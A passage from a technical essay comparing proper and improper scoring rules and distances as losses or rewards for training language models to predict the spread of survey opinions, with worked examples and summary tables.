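Training token probabilities with the Brier score can also be slow. Suppose half a group says yes and the model gives "yes" a probability of 1%. With two answers, the slope with respect to the raw score for "yes" has size 0.49 under cross-entropy but 0.02 under the Brier score, because the Brier slope contains an extra factor $p(1-p)$. Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarization models from scratch with the logarithmic score, the Brier score and the spherical score, a strictly proper relative of cosine similarity. On all three datasets, the logarithmic score converged fastest and ended best,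 and the Brier score came last. They suspected that the logarithmic score's larger early gradients were the reason, though they had also used hyperparameters chosen for that score to train with the other two. They reported gains from switching to the other scores for fine-tuning, when the model already had a reasonable distribution. These experiments didn't involve opinion surveys, and the slope argument doesn't apply to GRPO on stated percentages, because the optimizer never differentiates the reward.

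### The Cramér distance, for ordered answers

Neither penalty takes account of the order of the answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance for that reason, as Santurkar and colleagues did. But a developer doesn't have to give up properness to respect order. The Cramér distance compares cumulative shares, meaning the fraction of people who gave answer $j$ or any earlier one, and squares the differences:

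$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left(P_j-O_j\right)^2,\qquad P_j=\sum_{i\le j}p_i,\quad O_j=\sum_{i\le j}o_i.$$

When the target is a single outcome, forecasters call this penalty the ranked probability score. The 1-Wasserstein distance sums the absolute values of the same differences instead of their squares.

The argument for the Brier score also applies at each cut of the scale. The mean of $O_j$ is the cumulative share under the mean belief, so each expected squared term is smallest when $P_j$ equals that share. The cumulative shares determine the individual shares, so the best report is unique.

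The two reports on the education item from the training-loop example show how accounting for the order of the answers changes the score. The Brier divergence is 0.020 both for 44, 44, 8, 4, which puts the ten misplaced points on the neighbouring answer, and for 44, 34, 8, 14, which puts them on the answer at the far end. Their Cramér distances are 0.010 and 0.029, close to the one-to-three ratio of their Wasserstein distances. Forward KL also separates the reports, at about 0.02 and 0.06, but it ignores order and would give the same values if the options were reshuffled. Its values differ because ten extra points are a much larger relative error for an answer that 3.9% of people gave than for one that 34% gave.

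With only two answers, the Cramér distance is half the Brier divergence, so the two small examples can't tell them apart except by scale. These are the expected penalties (rows are not comparable with one another):

| Penalty | A, report 0.70 | A, report 0.90 | B, report 0.66 | B, report 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(observed ‖ report) | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.202 | 0.413 |
| Brier divergence | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.173 | 0.288 |
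| Cramér distance | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.086 | 0.144 |

A developer can adjust the Cramér distance without losing the incentive to report true beliefs. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that it remains a score divergence when each cut has its own non-negative weight. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", a developer could give extra weight to the cut between agreement and disagreement. Every cut needs a positive weight, because reports that differ only at a cut with zero weight would get the same score. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the scoringrules software library, also lists a ranked logarithmic score, which applies the logarithmic score at each cut. It takes the order of the answers into account and keeps the severe penalties of cross-entropy.

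### Bellemare's comparison with the Wasserstein distance

Machine-learning researchers ran into this issue while looking for a loss that would give a model partial credit for predictions close to the outcome. Many had chosen the Wasserstein distance. In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) examined the effect of estimating that loss from samples, as training nearly always does. They defined a distance as having unbiased sample gradients if the gradient computed from $m$ observations equals, on average, the gradient computed from the true distribution.

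The Wasserstein distance fails this test even when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the true share of yes is $q$, the report is $p$, and we draw one observation. The sample loss is $1-p$ if the observation is yes and $p$ if it is no, so its average slope is $1-2q$. Because this slope doesn't depend on $p$, gradient descent pushes the report all the way to 0 or 1. The paper also proves that for every sample size there are distributions for which the bias stays above a fixed constant.

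The slope of the Cramér distance is linear in the observed cumulative shares. Those shares are correct on average, so the slope computed from a sample is too. Bellemare and colleagues considered the family of distances that replace the square with another power. The slope then involves the difference in cumulative shares raised to a power one lower, which is linear only for the square, so only the Cramér distance in this family has unbiased gradients. This is the previous section's argument about linear slopes, applied to optimization.

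Their first experiment had three outcomes, with values 0, 1 and 10, and a model that had to give 1 and 10 the same probability. The model could not match the target distribution exactly. Minimizing the Cramér distance brought the Wasserstein distance close to the lowest achievable, and clearly closer than minimizing KL did. Training on the Wasserstein distance itself, one sample at a time, put most of the probability on 0 and resulted in a larger Wasserstein distance than minimizing KL.

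In the second experiment, a small neural network predicted the year of a song, from 1922 to 2011, using 90 audio features. Each song has one year, so the setting resembles Example A with 90 ordered answers. Training with the Cramér distance gave the lowest root mean squared error, 8.89 years, and the lowest Wasserstein loss on test songs. KL training was slightly better on log-likelihood. Bellemare and colleagues read the result as confirming the importance of unbiased gradients, but bias can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why the Wasserstein-trained network did worse on the same single-sample loss it was trained on. They also noted that this network trained relatively slowly, which seems a likelier cause. The experiment therefore supports using the Cramér distance for ordered answers, but is weaker evidence about how much damage an improper loss does.

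### Any similarity between answers

Many survey questions have answer options without a clean order. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, which introduced the SubPOP dataset, includes a question about how being Asian affects people's ability to get ahead in the United States. The options are, in order, "helps a lot", "helps a little", "hurts a little", "hurts a lot", "neither helps nor hurts", and "refused". "Neither helps nor hurts" comes after "hurts a lot" although it belongs in the middle, and "refused" doesn't belong on the scale.

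The Cramér distance would still be strictly proper with the options in their listed order, because the check above works for any fixed order. But it would weight errors wrongly, counting a move from "helps a little" to "neither" as three steps and a move from "helps a little" to "hurts a little" as one.

The kernel divergence from the previous section is more flexible, because the developer chooses its table of dissimilarities $h(i,j)$. If the only error in a report is that it moves a share $\varepsilon$ from answer $i$ to answer $j$, the penalty is $h(i,j)\,\varepsilon^2$. Setting $h$ to 1 for every pair of different answers gives half the Brier divergence. Setting it to the number of steps between them gives the Cramér distance. If each answer is a point in space and $h$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the result is half the energy distance, which Bellemare and colleagues write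 as

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from one distribution and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other.

For the SubPOP question, a developer could put the five substantive answers on a line, one step apart, with "neither" in the middle, and place "refused" two steps from "neither" at a right angle to the line. Wrongly moving ten percentage points from "helps a little" to "neither" then adds a penalty of 0.010, to "hurts a little" 0.020, and to "refused" 0.022. Straight-line distances between points always yield a valid penalty, so this is safer than filling in the table by hand, where a bad choice can make the "distance" negative.

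The squared maximum mean discrepancy starts from similarities instead. Given a table $k(i,j)$ that is positive definite (no set of differences yields a negative total), it is

$$\sum_{i,j}k(i,j)\,(p_i-o_i)(p_j-o_j).$$

This is the same family, with $h(i,j)=k(i,i)+k(j,j)-2k(i,j)$. The scoringrules documentation notes that, for one respondent, half the penalty is a proper score known as the kernel score. The penalty is quadratic in $o-p$, so its expected value splits the same way as the Brier divergence's, and the mean belief is again a best report.

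Strictness depends on the table. If it treats "not sure" and "don't know" as identical, the policy can shift probability between them for free. A less obvious failure comes from squaring the distances. Bellemare and colleagues point out that with squared distances the energy distance reduces to a difference between averages. On a numbered scale this is the mean value divergence, under which the truth only ties. Any power above 0 and below 2 avoids this. (All of this assumes that the policy states its distribution; Arabi and colleagues adapted the squared discrepancy to score individual samples.)

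### Opinion training with a proper loss

Cross-entropy is the proper loss with the best record on opinion data. In Jo's experiment on OpinionQA, some of the untrained model's error came from overconfidence. Flattening all its distributions by one factor reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Choosing the best factor for each question, which requires knowing the answers, reduced it to 0.11. The trained model came close to that, at 0.13, on questions it had never seen.

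On the training questions, its distance was 0.12, which is hardly better. A policy that had memorized the shares would be near zero. Jo kept the version with the lowest validation loss, so training stopped before the policy could memorize them, and it still gave blended reports on questions it had trained on. This looks like the earlier case of the hundred indistinguishable questions, so properness probably mattered on the training questions too. The training also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in nearly all the topics Jo displays.

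*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* fine-tuned four models with forward KL on 3,229 Pew questions and 22 groups. On OpinionQA, the models reached average Wasserstein distances between 0.094 and 0.106. A uniform guess scored 0.178, and resampled groups of real respondents differed from the originals by 0.031. Training on a quarter of the data produced roughly three quarters of the improvement. The fit also improved for groups absent from training, such as people aged 18 to 29.

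Two comparisons in the same work bear on the choice of loss. The first varied the training target for Llama-2-7B. Repeating each question 100 times, with individual answers in the observed proportions, gave a distance of 0.107, and using the observed shares directly gave 0.106. These results should be nearly the same because cross-entropy is an average over respondents. Training only on each group's most common answer gave 0.163, compared with 0.173 with no training. Cross-entropy was still a proper loss in that case, but the model was learning to predict which answer would be most common.

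The second comparison trained the same model on 90% of OpinionQA with either forward KL or the Wasserstein distance as the loss. On the remaining questions, both versions had similar Wasserstein distances, but the one trained with forward KL had a lower KL. The similar Wasserstein distances don't show that the two versions were equally truthful, because that measure is improper and could score a distorted report as well as a truthful one. The Wasserstein-trained version's higher KL is consistent with distortion, though it might only reflect too little probability on rare answers, which KL penalizes heavily. Neither Jo nor the SubPOP work compared cross-entropy with the Brier or Cramér penalties, so for opinion data the choice among proper losses still rests mostly on theory and on results from other tasks.

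The order of the arguments of the KL divergence also needs checking in this literature. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) describes its loss as KL divergence and writes it with the model's distribution first. If the code follows that formula, the best report in Example B is 0.73 instead of 0.66.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether training with cross-entropy gets the spread of opinion right. They measured the probability that two random members of a group give the same answer (0.41 for the education item) and divided the model's value by the human one. Before training, three of their four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were far too concentrated. After about 3,000 training examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model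 on each of three large surveys. Small datasets could make the ratio worse at first. For example, the one model that started near 1 rose to 2.22 on the General Social Survey, an American poll, before it recovered.

They also proved that the gap between the two probabilities is at most the square root of KL(observed ‖ report), if the observed shares are the target. The bound is loose. For the report of 44, 44, 8 and 4 on the education item, it allows a gap of 0.15, but the actual gap is 0.02. Still, it guarantees that a policy with a small enough forward KL can't be badly overconcentrated. A small gap doesn't guarantee a small KL, because a group that splits 70 to 30 and a report of 30 to 70 have the same probability of a matching pair. A ratio of 1 therefore shows that the model has the right amount of disagreement, but not whether it has the right side in the majority.

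## Rewards under which a distorted report scores best

Most of the distances that researchers use to score opinion predictions are not Bregman divergences. Total variation, Jensen–Shannon divergence, squared Hellinger distance and reverse KL, which is KL(report ‖ observed), are all $f$-divergences. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) proved in *Information Measures* that forward KL is the only $f$-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence, and so the only one that corresponds to a proper score, even for questions with just two answers. Their proof doesn't give the direction or size of the distortion, so each distance needs its own calculation. In Example B, where the mean belief is 0.66, the best reports calculated below range from 0.30 to 1.00.

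### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

With two possible answers, both distances equal the absolute gap between the reported and observed yes shares, so reporting the median of the possible observed shares minimizes the expected distance. In Example A, the single respondent says yes with probability 0.7, making the observed share 1, so the median is also 1. Reporting 100% yes gives an expected distance of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for a truthful report of 70%. In Example B, the median is 0.9, as found earlier.

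With more answers and one respondent, total variation is one minus the share that the report gave to that respondent's answer. The expected reward therefore depends on $\sum_i q_i p_i$. Each percentage point placed on answer $i$ adds the same amount, proportional to $q_i$, however many points are already there, so the best report puts 100% on the most popular answer. Gneiting and Raftery call this reward the linear score and note that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

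A baseline in *SHALA-LLM* shows what happens when a developer trains on a reward of this kind. The reward is the probability that a rollout gave to the annotators' most common label. The policy can't be sure which label that will be, but the expected reward is still linear in the report, so the best report puts 100% on the likeliest candidate. The researchers tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average Jensen–Shannon distance to the annotators' shares was 0.375 without training and 0.477 with it, while accuracy on the most common label rose from 60% to 70%. The prompt for this dataset demands "a calibrated probability distribution", but the reward pointed the other way. (These are single training runs.)

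*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that total variation is the special case of the Wasserstein distance in which moving probability between any two different answers costs 1. With a single respondent, all the reported probability has to end up on that person's answer. If moving from answer $j$ to answer $i$ costs $c(j,i)$, the distance is

$$\sum_j p_j\,c(j,i),$$

which is linear in the report, whatever the costs are. So some report that puts everything on one answer is always optimal, and the costs determine which answer it is. When every move costs 1, it is the most popular answer. When the cost is the number of steps along the scale, it is the median respondent's answer. Squaring the number of steps doesn't help. Gneiting and Raftery note that for numerical outcomes, a score based on squared differences favors a forecast that puts everything on the mean.

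Suppose 40% of a group thinks the government spends too little on something, 25% about the right amount, and 35% too much. The policy's beliefs match these shares exactly, and the reward compares its report with one random respondent's answer. The table gives expected distances, with the lowest in each column in bold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two sets of cumulative shares.

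| Report (%) | Total variation | Wasserstein | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Cramér |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 25, 35 (true) | 0.655 | 0.935 | 0.568 | **0.468** |
| 100, 0, 0 | **0.600** | 0.950 | 0.600 | 0.950 |
| 0, 100, 0 | 0.750 | **0.750** | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 50, 0, 50 | 0.625 | 1.000 | **0.500** | 0.500 |

Under the Wasserstein distance, the best-scoring report puts everyone in a polarized group at the middle answer, even though that answer is the least popular of the three. Under Kolmogorov–Smirnov, the best-scoring report puts no one there. All of these distances except Cramér are improper, and they reward distorting the same belief in three different ways.

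A survey of a million people could give the same expected distances as the tiny survey in the table. This would happen if the policy assigned probabilities of 40, 25 and 35% to the group unanimously choosing the first, second and third answers.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found the same two distortions on a continuous scale. In their example, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, and each prediction is compared with a single observation. Under the area validation metric, which is the 1-Wasserstein distance in one dimension, a prediction of exactly 1/2 has an expected distance of 1/4, compared with 1/3 for the true distribution. Under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, a prediction that puts half the probability at each end has an expected distance of 1/2, compared with 3/4 for the true distribution. They concluded that the area metric encourages predictions with too little spread,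 because similar distortions still scored better than the truth in simulations with up to 25 observations.

When the policy is unsure of the shares, the best report under the Wasserstein distance is the median of each cumulative share. These medians always form a valid distribution because they can't decrease along the scale. Under total variation, the medians of the individual shares may not add up to one, so the best report typically moves them all up or down to a common quantile.

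*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) uses rewards of this kind with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. It trains small models to report the share of a group that would choose each survey answer, with a Wasserstein reward on OpinionQA and a Jensen–Shannon reward on GlobalOpinionQA. The targets are another model's predictions of each group's shares. The prompt asks what "a typical group" would choose without naming one, so the trained model gives one report per question and the program scores it against every group. In the version that averages these scores, disagreement between groups has the same effect as uncertainty about one group. If 60% of the groups had a yes share of 0.9 and the rest had 0.3, a report of 0.9 would earn the highest average Wasserstein reward.

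With averaging, Gemma-2-2B's Wasserstein-based score on OpinionQA test questions rose from 0.763 to 0.860, so the model learned something about the targets. But because the score uses the same distance as the reward, it can't show whether the reports moved to the average across groups or to the median.

### Hellinger distance, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Smooth distances don't push a report all the way to one of the possible targets. Take the squared Hellinger distance, $1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,o_i}$. Its expected value is

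$$1-\sum_i \sqrt{p_i}\;\mathbb{E}\sqrt{o_i}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is largest when $\sqrt{p_i}$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}\sqrt{o_i}$, so the best report is proportional to $(\mathbb{E}\sqrt{o_i})^2$. With one respondent, $o_i$ is either 0 or 1, so $\mathbb{E}\sqrt{o_i} = q_i$ and the best report is proportional to the squared shares. In Example A that gives 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. For the group split 40, 25 and 35, it gives about 46, 18 and 36. In Example B the best report is 0.69.

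For reverse KL, the expected penalty is $\sum_i p_i\log p_i-\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}\log o_i$. Setting its slope equal across answers gives

$$p_i \propto \exp\left(\mathbb{E}\log o_i\right),$$

the geometric mean of the possible shares, rescaled to add up to one. In Example B this is 0.73, the value found earlier by averaging log-odds.

The same calculation appears in work on merging the opinions of several experts or sensors, where the goal is to find one distribution close to all of theirs. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proves the geometric-mean result with Jensen's inequality. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) presents it alongside the result for forward KL, which is the ordinary average. The solution for squared Hellinger lies between the two. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) describes a family of pooling rules that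 raise each distribution to a power $\alpha$, average the results, undo the power and rescale. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the average, 1/2 gives the Hellinger solution, and the limit at 0 is the geometric mean. For Example B these are 0.66, 0.69 and 0.73.

A geometric mean is zero if any of the values being averaged is zero. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) calls reverse KL "zero-forcing" for this reason. If the policy assigns even a 1% probability to a survey result in which nobody picks a given answer, its best report for that answer is 0%. In Example A, one of the two answers always has an observed share of zero, so every report has an infinite expected penalty.

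A developer can remove the infinity by counting each respondent as, say, 99% one answer and 1% the other. The best report in Example A is then 0.86. With 99.9% and 0.1% it is 0.94, and it approaches 1 as the smaller percentage approaches zero. How far the policy exaggerates would therefore depend on a number chosen for numerical convenience.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has no comparable formula for the best report. With two answers, setting the slope to zero shows that the log-odds of the best report equal the average log-odds of the midpoints between that report and each possible target. The report appears on both sides of this equation, so one has to solve it by repeated substitution. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2019) gives an algorithm for any number of answers that starts from the average distribution and updates it repeatedly. In Example B, the first two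 updates move the report from 0.66 to 0.674 and then to 0.682, and it settles at 0.69. In Example A, it settles at 0.82.

How much a policy gains from these distortions depends on the reward. In Example B, reporting 0.69 instead of 0.66 lowers the expected squared Hellinger distance from 0.0538 to 0.0532, about 1%. The reduction under Jensen–Shannon divergence is about as small. Under total variation, the false report of 0.9 lowers the expected distance by 17%.

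The distortion also shrinks quickly as the policy becomes more certain. If the possible yes shares are 0.7 and 0.6 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, with the same probabilities, the mean belief is still 0.66. The best report is then 0.661 under squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.662 under reverse KL, and 0.70 under total variation. Near a match, the smooth distances all behave like a squared gap, but total variation, which is an absolute gap, never does. The choice between Jensen–Shannon divergence and a proper reward would hardly matter for a policy that already predicts large surveys well, but it matters when the policy's beliefs are widely spread or the target comes from only a handful of people.

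### Cosine similarity and the spherical score

Cosine similarity treats the two distributions as vectors and measures the angle between them:

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\,o_i}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert o\rVert},\qquad \lVert p\rVert=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Whether cosine similarity rewards a true report depends on what the report is compared with. A single respondent's answer is a vector with a 1 for the answer given, $i$, and 0 elsewhere, so the formula reduces to $p_i/\lVert p\rVert$. This is the spherical score, which Gneiting and Raftery list among the strictly proper rules. Its expected value is $\sum_i q_i\,p_i/\lVert p\rVert$, the length of $q$ times the cosine of the angle between $p$ and $q$. This is largest when $p$ and $q$ point the same way, which for two probability distributions means they are equal. In Example A, the true report of 70% yes scores 0.762 on average, and a report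 of 100% yes scores 0.700.

When the report is scored against observed shares, cosine similarity also divides by the length of $o$, which is greater for a lopsided distribution than for an even one. In Example B, the survey with 90% yes has length 0.906 and the one with 30% yes has length 0.762, so the division lowers the 90% survey's share of the total weight from 0.60 to 0.56. The best report is the average under the new weights, 0.63. This understates the majority, whereas the best report under every other improper distance here exaggerates it in Example B.

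Removing the division by $\lVert o\rVert$ fixes the distortion. The reward is then $\sum_i o_i\,p_i/\lVert p\rVert$, which is the spherical score averaged over all survey respondents and is strictly proper for a sample of any size. Srewa and colleagues define a cosine reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, that divides by both $\lVert o\rVert$ and $\lVert p\rVert$. They used it only to monitor training, so the distortion does not harm the policy.

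### Taking the square root of a distance

Developers may take a square root because it turns the Brier divergence into Euclidean distance, which is in the same units as the shares, or because it turns the Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger divergences into metrics, which satisfy the triangle inequality. The square root doesn't change which report is closest to a single known target. But it does change the average over possible targets, and the triangle inequality then allows a distorted report to score best.

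Suppose one possible target, $a$, has probability $w$ of at least one half. If the target is $a$, moving the report from $a$ to another point $p$ increases its distance from the target by the distance between $a$ and $p$. If the target is something else, the move reduces the report's distance from it by at most that same amount, by the triangle inequality. The expected distance from the target therefore changes by at least $(2w-1)$ times the distance moved, which is never negative, so reporting $a$ is optimal under any metric. That report is 1.00 in Example A and 0.90 in Example B.

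Even the Brier divergence therefore favors a distorted report once its square root is taken. The distortion is smaller when there are more than two possible answers and none has a share above one half. For example, if the group splits 40, 25 and 35 percent and one respondent is sampled, the best report under Euclidean distance is roughly 50, 19 and 31 percent.

The abbreviation JSD makes this easy to miss, because it can stand for the divergence or for its square root, the distance. Elle uses it for the distance and adds a footnote that researchers typically use the divergence. Among the training rewards, *APPA* subtracts the divergence from one and *SHALA-LLM* subtracts the distance. For a policy with the beliefs of Example B, the best report is 0.69 under the divergence and 0.90 under the distance.

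Thorarinsdottir and colleagues used the square-root form in their counterexample for the Hellinger distance, in which the true share is 0.25 but a forecast of 0.10 scores better than the true share. With one observation, the expected distance is 0.377 for the false forecast and 0.451 for the true one, and they found the same ordering in simulations with several larger sample sizes. A forecast of 0.10 is also the best report under the squared form, since 0.25² is one tenth of 0.25² + 0.75². Under the square-root form with one observation, the best forecast is 0, which is even more extreme and has an expected distance of 0.25.

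### Weights and thresholds

*SHALA-LLM* also multiplies its reward by the entropy of the observed shares, so that questions on which people disagree count for more. Such a weight can change the best report because the policy doesn't know the observed shares in advance. In Example B, the entropy is 0.47 bits if the survey finds 90% yes and 0.88 bits if it finds 30%. Multiplying each by its probability gives 0.28 and 0.35, so the less likely result now has more than half of the total weight. By the argument about metrics, a report of 0.30 then has the highest expected reward. Even the Brier divergence would favor 0.57 with this weight. The effect should mostly vanish in *SHALA-LLM* itself, because its version of GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which cancels any factor shared by all the rollouts.

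Another change is to give a fixed reward when the distance falls below a threshold and nothing otherwise. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) describes such a reward for a task in which a model estimates a preference vector. The model received a reward of 1 if the cosine similarity to the true vector exceeded 0.88. The researchers also tried thresholds of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and judged them by how well training went. Very high thresholds made rewards too rare for the model to learn from.

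A threshold reward gives the policy an incentive to maximize the chance that its report is close enough to the observed result, but no incentive to get any closer. Suppose the reward in Example B requires the reported share of yes to be within 0.10 of the observed share. The truthful report of 0.66 is more than 0.10 away from both possible results, so it never earns the reward. Any report between 0.80 and 1.00 earns it 60% of the time.

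A looser threshold doesn't reliably help. With a distance threshold of 0.35, a report of 0.60 is close enough to both results to always earn the reward, but the truthful report of 0.66 is slightly too far from 0.30 and earns it only 60% of the time. With a cosine threshold of 0.88, the truthful report ties with every report from about 0.59 to 1.00. With a cosine threshold of 0.95, it earns nothing, because its similarity to the nearer result is only 0.93. The stricter cosine threshold gives the policy a clearer signal about quality when the target is known, but it can leave the truthful report with no reward when the target is unknown.

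### The verdicts side by side

In the table, $p$ is the report, $o$ is the observed shares, and capital letters stand for cumulative shares. The last two columns give the reported share of yes that scores best. The truthful reports are 0.70 and 0.66, respectively. The column for one respondent assumes that the policy knows the group shares, as in Example A. The column for an uncertain belief assumes a survey so large that sampling noise is negligible, as in Example B.

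| Penalty, or reward where marked | Formula | One respondent | Uncertain belief | Best in A | Best in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (cross-entropy) | $\sum o_i\log(o_i/p_i)$ | strictly proper | strictly proper | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Brier divergence | $\sum (p_i-o_i)^2$ | strictly proper | strictly proper | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Cramér distance | $\sum (P_j-O_j)^2$ | strictly proper | strictly proper | 0.70 | 0.66 |
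| Kernel divergence | $-\frac12\sum h(i,j)(p_i-o_i)(p_j-o_j)$ | strictly proper for suitable $h$ | strictly proper for suitable $h$ | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Spherical score (reward) | $\sum o_i\,p_i/\lVert p\rVert$ | strictly proper | strictly proper | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Mean value divergence | $\left(\sum i\,p_i-\sum i\,o_i\right)^2$ | proper; ties with three or more answers | proper; ties with three or more answers | 0.70 | 0.66 |
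| Zero-one score (reward) | observed share of the report's top answer | proper, with ties | proper, with ties | any above 0.50 | any above 0.50 |
| Cosine similarity (reward) | $\sum p_i\,o_i/(\lVert p\rVert\lVert o\rVert)$ | strictly proper | improper | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | mean KL from $p$ and $o$ to their midpoint | improper | improper | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | $1-\sum\sqrt{p_i\,o_i}$ | improper | improper | 0.84 | 0.69 |
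| Reverse KL | $\sum p_i\log(p_i/o_i)$ | infinite for every report | improper | none | 0.73 |
| Total variation | $\frac12\sum\lvert p_i-o_i\rvert$ | improper | improper | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1-Wasserstein distance | $\sum\lvert P_j-O_j\rvert$ | improper | improper | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | $\max\lvert P_j-O_j\rvert$ | improper | improper | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Euclidean, Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon distances | square roots of the Brier, squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon formulas | improper | improper | 1.00 | 0.90 |
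| Linear score (reward) | $\sum o_i\,p_i$ | improper | improper | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Threshold on the gap (reward) | 1 if the gap in yes shares is below 0.10, otherwise 0 | improper | improper | any above 0.90 | any between 0.80 and 1.00 |

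## How the choice of survey target changes the best report

Most training targets fall between the single respondent of Example A and the very large survey of Example B. Some combine several groups or come from another model instead of a survey. Under a strictly proper reward, the best report is the mean belief for a survey of any size, but under an improper reward it can change with the survey's size even when the group and the policy's beliefs stay the same.

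### Surveys with a handful of respondents

Suppose 70% of a group says yes, the policy's estimate of that share is correct, and the penalty is the absolute gap between the reported and observed shares of yes. The best report is then the median of the possible survey results, weighted by their probabilities. With one respondent, the median is 100%. With two, the observed share is 0% with probability 0.09, 50% with probability 0.42, and 100% with probability 0.49. The probability of 50% or less is 0.51, so the median is 50%. With three respondents, the median is two thirds.

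| Respondents | Best report, absolute gap | Best report, squared Hellinger | Best report, squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the absolute gap, the best report is the median of the shares the survey might find. It jumps up and down because a small survey can find only a few different shares, and the median has to be one of them. The mean and median number of yes answers differ by at most about 0.69, so with $n$ respondents the best report is within $0.69/n$ of a known share. With 50 respondents, the minimum group size that Ma and colleagues used, the difference is at most 1.4 percentage points. Misreporting can also improve the expected gap very little. With two respondents, the best report lowers it only from 0.294 to 0.290.

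The Hellinger distance, the square root of the penalty in the table, can be just as irregular. In the earlier counterexample by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, the false forecast also scored better than the true one with 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations, but worse with 3 or 4. Someone who tested only one small sample size could easily conclude that the distance was safe.

### Opinions that few people hold

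Suppose that 3% of a group holds some opinion and the survey has 20 respondents. The probability that none of the 20 holds it is $0.97^{20}$, or about 0.54. Because this is more than half, the median survey share is zero, and so zero is the best report under the absolute gap. Its average error is 0.030, compared with 0.033 for the truthful report of 3%.

In general, if a fraction $q$ of the group gives an answer, all $n$ respondents avoid it with probability $(1-q)^n$. This is at least one half when

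$$q \le 1-2^{-1/n} \approx \frac{0.69}{n}.$$

Interviewing more people lowers this threshold but never removes it. Bellemare and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the Wasserstein loss, showing that for every sample size there is a divided group for which the best report is that everyone gives the same answer.

With more than two answers, the reported shares must add up to 100%, so a policy that cuts a rare answer to zero must move its probability to other answers. Suppose a group splits 60, 37 and 3%, and the survey again has 20 respondents. The medians of the three observed shares are 60, 35 and 0%, which add up to only 95%. Under total variation, adding a point to an answer increases the distance if the observed share is no higher than the reported share, and reduces it otherwise. The probability of an increase is 58% for the first answer, 53% for the second and 54%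 for the third. The second answer has the lowest probability, so it gets the missing five points, and the best report is 60, 40 and 0%. Its expected distance is 0.1025, compared with 0.1030 for the true shares, so the incentive to erase the small minority is very weak.

If there are many rare answers, setting them all to zero would leave too much probability to assign elsewhere. Suppose one answer has 70% and ten others have 3% each. The medians add up to only 70%, and the remaining 30 points reduce the reward least when they go to the rare answers. The truthful report is among the best, but a report that gives 5% to six of the rare answers and nothing to the other four does equally well. The policy therefore has an incentive to report the correct total for the rare answers, but not to divide it correctly among them.

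Under the Wasserstein distance, a rare answer at the end of a scale doesn't get this protection. The cumulative share just before the last answer depends only on how many people gave the last answer, so the two-answer rule applies to it exactly. On the education item, 3.9% said extra spending "should not be done". If a group with those views has 17 or fewer respondents, the best Wasserstein report for that answer is 0%.

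### The size and noise of published targets

Some opinion datasets do include groups this small. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) lists each of its 22 groups' share of one Pew survey, Wave 82. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2021) reports that 2,596 people answered that survey. Multiplying each share by 2,596 gives the approximate group sizes below.

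The table also shows a noise floor for each group, which estimates how much the survey result would change if Pew repeated the survey with different people. To compute it, Suh and colleagues drew a random sample of the original size from the group's respondents, with replacement. They then recomputed the answer shares and measured their Wasserstein distance from the original shares. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the results over all the OpinionQA questions they used for testing.

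| Group | Respondents in Wave 82 (approx.) | Rare answers to report as 0% (two options, absolute gap) | Noise floor | Distance of the fine-tuned Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,716 | below 0.04% | 0.012 | 0.084 |
| Jewish | 52 | below 1.3% | 0.058 | 0.115 |
| Hindu | 23 | below 3.0% | 0.079 | 0.157 |
| Muslim | 18 | below 3.8% | 0.089 | 0.144 |
| Atheist | 16 | below 4.2% | 0.035 | 0.098 |

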